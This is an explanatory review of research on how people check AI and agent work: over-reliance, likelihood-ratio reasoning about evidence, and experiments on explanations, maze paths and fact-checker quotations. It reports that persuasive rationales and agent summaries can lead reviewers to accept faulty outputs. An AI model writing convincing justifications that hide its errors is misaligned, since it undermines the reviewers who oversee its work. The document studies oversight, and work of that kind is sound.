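# What to show people who review AI work: general explanations or evidence about likely failures

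## What a reviewer has to decide, and what can help

AI systems answer questions, write reports, change software and carry out tasks on the web, and some of that work is wrong, so someone has to check it before anyone acts on it. Researchers in human–computer interaction, psychology and AI safety study how well people check this work and what helps them do it better. A reviewer can be shown an account of how the system reached its result, or evidence about the ways such work usually goes wrong, but has limited time for either.

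*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser, to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on Apartments.com. The agent answers "10 Ferris St". It correctly switched on the student filter and sorted the listings by price, but it searched Highland Park, Michigan, instead of Detroit. The user can't tell this from the answer alone, and has to decide whether to call the landlord right away or first spend a few minutes checking whether the agent missed a cheaper apartment.

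That person is the reviewer, who decides whether to accept, correct or reject a piece of AI work, called the output. A particular defect in the output, such as the wrong city, is a fault. A failure mode is a kind of fault that recurs, such as agents setting the wrong search options.

### The four results of a review

An output is either sound or faulty, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it. Correcting an output counts as rejecting it. This gives four possible results.

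| | The output is sound | The output is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer accepts it | Right decision | Over-reliance: the fault gets through |
| The reviewer rejects it | Under-reliance: a false alarm | Right decision: the fault is out |

Over-reliance is the act of accepting AI work that is wrong, and under-reliance is the act of rejecting or ignoring AI work that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that over-reliance is an action, not a feeling or an attitude, because people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

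The detection rate is the share of the faults present that reviewers find. It counts faults found rather than outputs rejected, because a reviewer can reject a bad output for a bad reason. Someone who turns down 10 Ferris St because the street looks noisy has made the right decision without finding the fault. A false alarm is a sound output, or a sound part of one, that a reviewer marks as faulty. The detection rate has to be read alongside false alarms, because a reviewer who marks everything as faulty would have a perfect detection rate.

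Overall accuracy can hide all of this. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are faulty. A reviewer who accepts everything makes 80 right decisions. So does a reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 faulty outputs but also rejects 16 of the 80 sound ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) makes the general point that a team's accuracy can rise because people follow correct advice more often or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and that accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

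Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, built a measure that avoids this problem. They sort a model's answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly from the answer alone. They then show raters the model's justification, calculate how often they judge correctly in each group, and average the four rates with equal weight. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but scores 0.5 on this measure, no better than guessing.

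Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten compared only the final decision with the advice, as the table above does. Another ten also considered participants' answers from before they saw the advice, and left out cases where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at the start. By that stricter measure, a person who starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice and stays wrong has not over-relied. The simpler measure suits the review of agent work better, because someone who hands an apartment search to an agent has usually not done the search already.

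Rejecting a correct answer and accepting an incorrect one seldom do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers ASHAs, community health workers in India, who use a chatbot for advice. An ASHA who rejects a correct answer relies instead on her training, supervisors and peers, but one who acts on an incorrect answer may give a patient the wrong dose.

There is one more standard, which concerns the person and the AI together. Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), speak of complementary performance when the two together are more accurate than either is alone. The usual formal version, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets it out, requires the team's error to be strictly lower than the smaller of the two separate errors:

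error(team) < min(error(person), error(AI))

A reviewer who approves whatever an agent produces can never meet this condition, because the team is then exactly as accurate as the agent.

People working with AI sometimes do better than either would alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran 24 trivia matches in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On the bonus questions, a team first answered alone, then saw two agents' suggestions, then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly picked AI suggestion 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% a team would have reached by always choosing the better of the two suggestions. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI have different weaknesses, so working together may help less in ordinary work.

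### What a reviewer can be given

For the apartment search, a designer could put any of these in front of the reviewer:

- an account of the system's reasoning: the agent looked for student apartments, sorted them by price and took the cheapest;
- evidence about this output, such as the results page in the state in which the agent left it, with "Highland Park, MI" in the location box;
- a warning about how the system usually fails, for instance that it sometimes searches a neighbouring town;
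- instructions on how to look: compare the location in the search box with the city in the request.

The account of the reasoning is a general explanation. It explains why the system produced its output, and its form doesn't depend on the task or the task's likely faults. The results page, the warning and the instructions are all failure-mode evidence, which is information someone chose because it bears on whether an output has a fault typical of its task.

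That choice matters, not the format. A photograph of the building is evidence about the output, but it has no bearing on what apartment searches tend to get wrong. The warning "AI can make mistakes" and the instruction "check carefully" are as general as the explanation, because a reviewer can't learn from them which mistakes to expect or where to look. A useful warning is a behaviour description, a statement of how often or in what way a system fails on a described kind of case. The most complete kind of useful instruction is a fault-specific procedure, a set of steps for finding one class of fault.

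General explanations and evidence about likely failures differ in degree. If the agent's account happened to mention Highland Park, anyone who remembered the request would see the fault. But an account can also hide a fault. Zhang and colleagues note that a summary may describe how the agent found a product that meets every condition when the agent never applied the right filters.

A rationale can contain some information about errors even if nobody designed it for checking. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined the reasons that language models gave for labelling classroom talk, and found patterns of wording that predict whether a label is correct. The patterns made wrong labels from GPT-5 and o3 fairly easy to spot, but those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harder. According to the study, these patterns may become less predictive as models write more fluently. A person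 reading a single rationale also may not notice a pattern found across many.

### Evidence that separates faulty outputs from sound ones

How much a piece of information should move a reviewer depends on a comparison. How likely is the reviewer to see it if the output has the fault, and how likely if it does not? Differential evidence is evidence that would probably look different in the two cases. The term is a working definition and not an established one, but the idea is old. It comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a version in odds, where the odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite. Applied to a review, it reads:

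odds of a fault after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the output is faulty ÷ chance of seeing it if the output is sound)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. At a value of 1 the evidence changes nothing, however interesting it is to read.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20% of an agent's outputs are faulty, so the odds of a fault are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A certain sign, perhaps a mismatch between the place in the request and the place in the search box, appears in 90% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 9. When the reviewer sees it, the odds rise to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and the probability of a fault rises from 20% to 69%. Counting gives the same answer, because out of 100 outputs, 18 faulty ones and 8 sound ones show the sign, and 18 out of 26 is 69%.

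Now suppose a plausible rationale comes with 90% of faulty outputs and 95% of sound ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, so reading it lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a fault only from 20% to 19%.

Likewise, if the reviewer looks for the mismatch and does not find it, the odds of a fault fall to 0.25 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), a chance of just under 3%. A missing rationale would raise the chance of a fault to 33%, but only 6 outputs in 100 lack one.

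How a reviewer should act on such a figure depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Rejecting is better when the odds of a fault exceed the harm of rejecting a sound output divided by the harm of accepting a faulty one. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is a probability of 50%. Seeing the sign, unlike reading the rationale, then changes the decision from accepting to rejecting. If accepting a faulty output is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 9%. The reviewer should then accept no output without further evidence, whether or not it comes with a rationale. The most valuable evidence is the kind that can bring the probability of a fault below the threshold, as the absence of the mismatch does.

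Whether a piece of evidence helps a reviewer tell faulty outputs from sound ones depends on the fault. For example, the student filter being on for 10 Ferris St is good evidence against a missing filter but almost no evidence about whether the city is right. A reviewer can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent of each other, both among faulty outputs and among sound ones. An agent's answer and its summary of its own work may repeat the same misunderstanding, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

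Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves its reader's decisions. They start with an ideal reader who draws every correct inference, and prove that an explanation is worth nothing to this reader if a program computes it only from the input and the prediction and the reader already has both. Such an explanation adds no information, though it may help real people use information that they would otherwise have overlooked. The proof also requires the reader to have everything the explanation was computed from, and in agent work the reader often doesn't. The reviewer of the apartment search has the request and the answer but has not seen the trace, the record of the agent's steps. An honest report of the trace can therefore give even an ideal reader new information.

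Real reviewers also have to notice the evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people search for cues that something is wrong, and lists the ability to notice the relevant cues among the conditions for success. In the invented example, a reviewer who overlooks every second mismatch catches 9 of the 20 faulty outputs instead of 18, although each mismatch they do notice is still good reason for suspicion. Instructions on where to look can therefore matter as much as the evidence itself.

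People may also respond to the wrong features. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations in their trivia matches and tested how well each one alone predicted correct answers and players' choices. A language model's judgment of whether the explanation showed that the agent had understood the question predicted a correct answer with 76% accuracy, and the coherence of the reasoning did so with 72%. Other features predicted the players' choices, such as the presence of quotations (70%) and similarity of wording (66%). Only the grounding of the explanation in evidence ranked among the top six predictors of both. These are correlations from live play, so they do not prove that quotations caused the players' trust.

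Training can make the problem worse. Zhu and colleagues tested a small open model, Tulu3.1-8B, at successive stages of its training, using wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters had failed to spot from the answer alone. When raters also saw the justification, they caught 72% of these errors at one stage, but only 60% after the next, which tunes the model towards responses that people prefer. The raters were themselves language models, so the drop for human readers could be larger or smaller. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the later stage makes all justifications more fluent, which removes the cues that revealed the wrong ones. If so, the likelihood ratio in the formula moves towards 1.

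### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a population-matched sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. In response to an open question about whether and how they check AI results, 890 gave usable answers. Three quarters of these people said they check at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. A quarter said they compare the result with other sources, often through a search engine. Some of those who don't check said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI. These are self-reports, mostly about chatbots, and people may overstate how much they check.

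About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit misses the errors that are hard to see, and it would not have prompted a check of 10 Ferris St.

The respondents also marked the phrases they found helpful in sample notices. They disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew, and preferred advice to verify the results. Several wanted more than this advice, and one wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check." These preferences do not show which notice would help them catch more faults.

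## Do explanations of the AI's reasoning help reviewers?

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops explanations for AI systems, hope that readers will notice when an explanation makes no sense and distrust the answer. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments, mostly on single answers rather than the work of agents. People usually accept an AI's answer more often when it comes with an explanation, and in many experiments they also accept more wrong answers. The clearest exception is a set of maze experiments in which the explanation made the fault visible.

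### What the usual explanations contain

Feature weights suit data in tables. A program that predicts whether a student will pass a course might show how strongly study time, absences and earlier failures each pushed the prediction up or down. Highlighting colours the words in a text that most affected the prediction, and a heat map marks the regions of an image that did. One method for making heat maps, occlusion sensitivity, covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much the prediction changes.

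Feature weights, highlights and heat maps show a reviewer which parts of the input the system used, but not whether it was right to use them. They can also draw attention away from the rest of the input. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* gives the example of a review that opens with praise and ends with criticism. A reader who sees only the opening highlighted may stop there and miss the criticism.

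A written rationale gives reasons for the answer in ordinary sentences, and language models usually supply one without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rationale explains why the answer is supposed to be correct, but may not describe how the model reached it. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) says that the leading developers seem to show users a summary of this reasoning.

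### The older experiments

Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight early user studies that seemed to show that explanations help, and found none in which a person and an AI together did better than the AI alone. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than people are, anything that persuades them to agree with it more often will raise their accuracy.

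Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and analysed about 100 in each condition. In two of the tasks, one using beer reviews and the other book reviews, workers judged whether each of 50 reviews was mostly positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. In another, they answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time.

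Some workers had no help, others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted text for the reviews and, for the LSAT, short rationales written by a person. For the reviews, the full bonus required at least 90% accuracy, so workers could not earn it by copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When they also saw the words the AI based its answer on, they were right 88% of the time. On the other tasks too, person and AI together did better than either alone, and explanations added no significant improvement.

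This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes taught workers to rely on the AI less.

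The team also tried explanations that argued for each of the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not rise, perhaps because people who doubted the AI's answer still had to find the right one.

Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in tasks that involved predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Explanations did not make people more accurate than the AI's predictions alone did, according to the summary in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which pooled the results of many experiments and reached much the same conclusion about explanations based on features or rules.

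In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and having the AI explain its answers made no significant difference.

Medical training doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance on AI. In 2024, Kayser and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with advice from an AI. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, but adding heat maps reduced it.

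### Rationales from language models

Language models write far more fluent explanations than the older systems. To test whether this fluency changes the result, Marusich and colleagues had 320 people judge from a short profile either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone or with a rationale in a neutral, persuasive or very persuasive style. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral rationale than when it came alone, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. The extra agreement seemed to come largely from cases where the prediction was wrong, although the team had not planned this analysis.

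A field experiment with more experienced readers gave a similar result. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals without AI, with only an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. An earlier paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners.

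Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI, one shown only recommendations and the other also shown rationales, outperformed the group without it. Adding rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve the quality of their decisions. Lane and colleagues also saw signs that the rationales may lead evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

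Two other experiments measured separately how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and prepared chatbot responses, half of which were wrong. Palod and colleagues gave 125 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most participants were unlikely to solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, four of which were wrong.

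| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | A summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
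| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers was already high without explanations because the team had picked questions that most people get wrong. Even when the answer was wrong, explanations reduced the share of participants who would have asked a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. Links to sources made participants less likely to accept wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

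In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning text raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. Overall, people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with the reasoning text, the same percentage as with arguments for and against the answer. These figures don't fully support the study's conclusion that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

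Reviewers accepted wrong answers least often when shown the arguments for and against. This would matter most where a missed fault does great harm. But each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments by 25 people, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

The participants' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. They said 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They said the same of only 56.5% of the reasoning texts. When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

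### What readers overlook

A reviewer often knows something the AI does not, such as what a client said on the phone. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether reading an AI's reasoning makes people neglect such knowledge. The 752 participants played hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

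In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the other ratings in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating.

In those later rounds, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning text, 81.3% with a short text and 81.7% with a long one. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2% without reasoning text, 16.2% with the short text and 15.0% with the long one. These losses are small, but they appeared even though people had already committed to a decision and knew what the AI was missing.

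Readers also notice some errors in a rationale much more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in rationales for moral judgments about situations shown in pictures. Each of 800 crowd workers read one rationale and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69.0% of the rationales with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the rationales with no error. A confident tone made them less likely to flag an error.

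Missing steps were also the most common error in rationales from six models that the team had not altered. But every participant saw a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged better without one.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Such a contradiction is differential evidence, but reviewers can't count on finding one, because the other nine wrong answers had consistent explanations.

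An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. In a 2024 experiment with 160 people, Spitzer and colleagues paired correct advice with incorrect explanations. These explanations worsened the joint performance of people and AI. People also picked up faulty reasoning from them, which hurt their performance afterwards.

### When an explanation lets people check the answer

Written rationales sometimes help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 people each answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, whose accuracy the researchers held at 60%. People who saw only the model's answer were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw its rationale were right 72.5% of the time, well above the model's own accuracy.

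The rationale led people to follow right answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%) and to replace more wrong answers with the right one (47.5% against 27.5%). Rationales by human experts, which the team took from Bansal and colleagues, brought accuracy to only 55.5%.

The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered correctly 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. Another puzzle experiment, with 100 people, also found no significant gain from explanations.

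The LSAT result is the strongest evidence in favour of rationales, but each condition had 20 people. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so the experiment doesn't establish complementary performance either. *LLM4Trust* (2026), another small study, found that 20 volunteers answering 12 questions were 29% more accurate with explanations from a language model than without them.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that results differ so much because an explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person only has to check whether it crosses a wall.

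Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. An explanation that makes an answer quick to check can help even when the AI is less accurate than the person, because the person can keep the answers that pass and work on the others.

On this view, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. A correct path proves that there is a way through, regardless of how the AI found it. Even a perfectly faithful list of feature weights can't show whether a particular defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld think that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

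Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of earlier experiments, most of which used feature weights or highlights. Complementary performance that might be due to the explanation appeared only where the explanation let people verify the answer. This support is weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were known.

Checking an explanation can sometimes confirm an answer but not refute it. If a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but there may still be another way through. Similarly, finding a bad argument in a rationale does not show that the answer is wrong.

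The theory may explain why rationales helped on the LSAT and not on the visual puzzles. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, but a sentence about shapes and patterns may leave the reader to search the puzzle again. Cohen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why the experts' rationales had so much less effect.

### The maze experiments

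Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simplified version of the idea is that a person checks when

chance that the AI is wrong × value of correcting the error > effort of checking

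Suppose the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a reviewer earns 50 cents for a right answer. If checking always leads to the right answer, it is worth 10 cents on average. If a right answer earns only one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would search a large maze for that. An explanation can make checking easy enough to be worth doing.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. The path was valid when the suggestion was right and went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

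One study varied the size of the maze. The highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance on small mazes (10 by 10 squares), where people could easily find the exit themselves, and no clear difference on medium ones (25 by 25). On large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced over-reliance. It also raised accuracy on large mazes, though the team had not planned that analysis. Finding the exit of a large maze takes a long search, so the path saves much more work than it does on a small one.

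Another study replaced the highlighted path with a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list described the same path, but a person had to trace it on the maze step by step to find out whether it hit a wall. On medium and large mazes, people over-relied on the AI more with the directions than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.

The team then made the fault easier to see. In one version the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and in another it continued in blue on the other side. With the blue path, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true acceptance rate is probably low but may not be zero.

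In one of the remaining studies, 114 participants over-relied on the AI less when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In another, 76 participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with the explanation for less money and doing it without for more. They gave up more money for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

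The highlighted path explains how the AI reached its answer, but it is also evidence about the one way this AI could fail. The researchers designed the paths to cross a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong and never when it was right. Real explanations are rarely this reliable. If the AI could also go wrong without crossing a wall, for example by starting from the wrong place, the path might look sound even when the suggestion was wrong.

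Reviewing an agent's work can be like checking a large maze, because redoing the task takes a long time. But the usual summary of that work is more like the written directions, and it can be worse, because it may leave out the step that went wrong.

### From "no benefit on average" to "no use"

The average effect of explanations depends on how often the AI is right, so these experiments don't show that explanations are useless. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an explanation without sources raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6. If the same shifts held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would rise by 0.9 × 11.0 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about 9.4 points. For an AI that is right only 20% of the time, accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points.

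But an explanation that raises accuracy can still do more harm than good. If the AI is right 80% of the time and accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the extra harm slightly outweighs the gain. Such an explanation might suit an organisation that wants its staff to follow a good AI more readily, but it makes reviewers worse at catching faults.

An experiment can also show no effect because it was too small to detect one. This is a fair objection to the puzzle experiments, which had 20 people per condition, but less so to the work of Bansal and colleagues. Their results for the beer reviews make it unlikely that highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised average accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

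A more serious limitation is that the tasks were simple. Workers took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so an explanation could save them little effort. By the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations should help least on such tasks. People in most of these experiments could also see the full input, so an explanation gave them less new information than an account of an agent's steps may give a reviewer.

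The results are harder to attribute to the use of crowd workers, because doctors also over-relied on written explanations, and the rationales in the innovation experiment brought no gain among evaluators who included 72 experts. Crowd workers do have less at stake than professionals, and the maze studies show that rewards matter. Chen and colleagues think expertise could help or hurt, since experts may trust their own knowledge more or may be more easily impressed by the technical language of their field.

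Many of the older results come from systems that could only highlight words or list weights. The problem remains with newer models, since rationales from GPT-4o raised agreement without raising accuracy. But the good LSAT result came from a more recent model, ChatGPT-5. Better models may write rationales that are easier to check, though they may also write more convincing rationales for wrong answers.

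Most of these experiments also tested the explanation as a whole. But an explanation may contain both a useful fact and an argument for the answer, and the two could have opposite effects. A fact-checking experiment that separated evidence from reasoning is therefore especially informative.

Explanations also have uses beyond helping someone accept or reject an answer. Fok and Weld limit their argument to such decisions and say that a faithful explanation may well help developers debug a system or predict whether it will work on new cases. If highlights show that a classifier judges beer reviews by the name of the brewery, a developer learns something important, even if every answer so far was right. Someone refused a loan may need to know which facts counted against them to appeal, whether or not the same list helps the bank's reviewer catch mistakes.

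## Evidence about the particular output, shown without a verdict

An AI fact-checker can show a reviewer the passages it found, its reasoning about them and its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested these parts separately at Google DeepMind. Reviewers with little practice became more accurate when they saw only the passages. The reasoning and the verdict helped them when the fact-checker was right but misled them when it was wrong. Once reviewers had more practice, even the passages no longer improved their accuracy.

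### How the fact-checker works

The reviewers judged 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was treated as correct. A sentence with even one false claim counted as inaccurate.

The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, which the team trained on demonstrations by human fact-checkers. It works in five steps:

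1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for information that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, copied word for word from the search results.
4. It explains, claim by claim, what the quotations imply.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and then on the whole sentence.

In a sample display, the assistant finds two claims in a sentence about strawberries: that they contain vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day. It quotes one page that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another that gives the vitamin C content of 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 mg. It then rates both claims accurate.

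The team ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and threw out the runs with the wrong format, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the assistant's verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it as the assistant's confidence. In most displays, reviewers saw material from a single run that had given the most common verdict.

### Why people checked only the doubtful sentences

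The assistant's verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences. People working without it were right for 75.1%, and majority votes among them were right for 80.6%, so handing every sentence to people would have made the results less accurate.

But the assistant was much weaker where its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while majority votes among people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes on these 280 sentences and the assistant's verdicts on the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The team chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

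This division of labour makes the assistant's help risky, because people see its work only on the cases where it is least reliable and where they already perform better than it does.

### What the ten groups saw

For the main experiment, the team recruited ten separate groups of about 72 people online. One group worked without the assistant, and the other nine saw different parts of its output, with warnings that the material could be misleading. Each group still had to judge the sentence for itself and could search the web.

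The table compares each display to having no help, on the 280 doubtful sentences. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the assistant's verdict on the sentence, even when the display didn't show it.

| What people saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
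| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Reasoning or confidence, without a verdict (two groups) | More accurate | No clear change |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | More accurate | Less accurate |
| All of these, plus confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two opposing runs ("debate") | No clear change | No clear change |

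Search results with quotations gave the highest overall accuracy, 73.3%. Unassisted accuracy is 69.3% in the main chart but 67.3% in the appendix, and only the lower figure fits the breakdown by right and wrong verdicts. When the assistant was right, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with quotations and 61.5% without, not a significant difference.

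Adding the reasoning and the verdicts helped more when the assistant was right, bringing people's accuracy in those cases to 86%. But overall accuracy with this display was only 69.8%, which implies that people were right about 45% of the time when the assistant was wrong. Earlier studies found the same pattern with written rationales.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in their chatbot experiment. When answers came with links to sources, adding an explanation raised people's acceptance of wrong answers by almost nine percentage points, to 76.9%. In both experiments, a persuasive account of the answer seems to have reduced the benefit of the evidence beside it.

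The advantage of quotations is less certain than these figures suggest. If quotations had no effect, a difference in overall accuracy this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the team compared each of nine displays against no help. If none of them had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look this good about 19% of the time. Quotations also did significantly better than the debate and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other displays.

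The team repeated part of the experiment with a bonus of an hour's pay for people who were right at least 80% of the time. With the bonus, people were right 72.4% of the time with quotations and 68.9% without help, but the difference was not significant. The bonus also did not stop people from following wrong verdicts when they saw the assistant's reasoning, although money had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments.

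The quotations didn't save time either. People spent longer on each sentence with any of the displays than with no help, and longest when they saw search results alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have read the results carefully or opened the linked pages.

### Arguments for both verdicts

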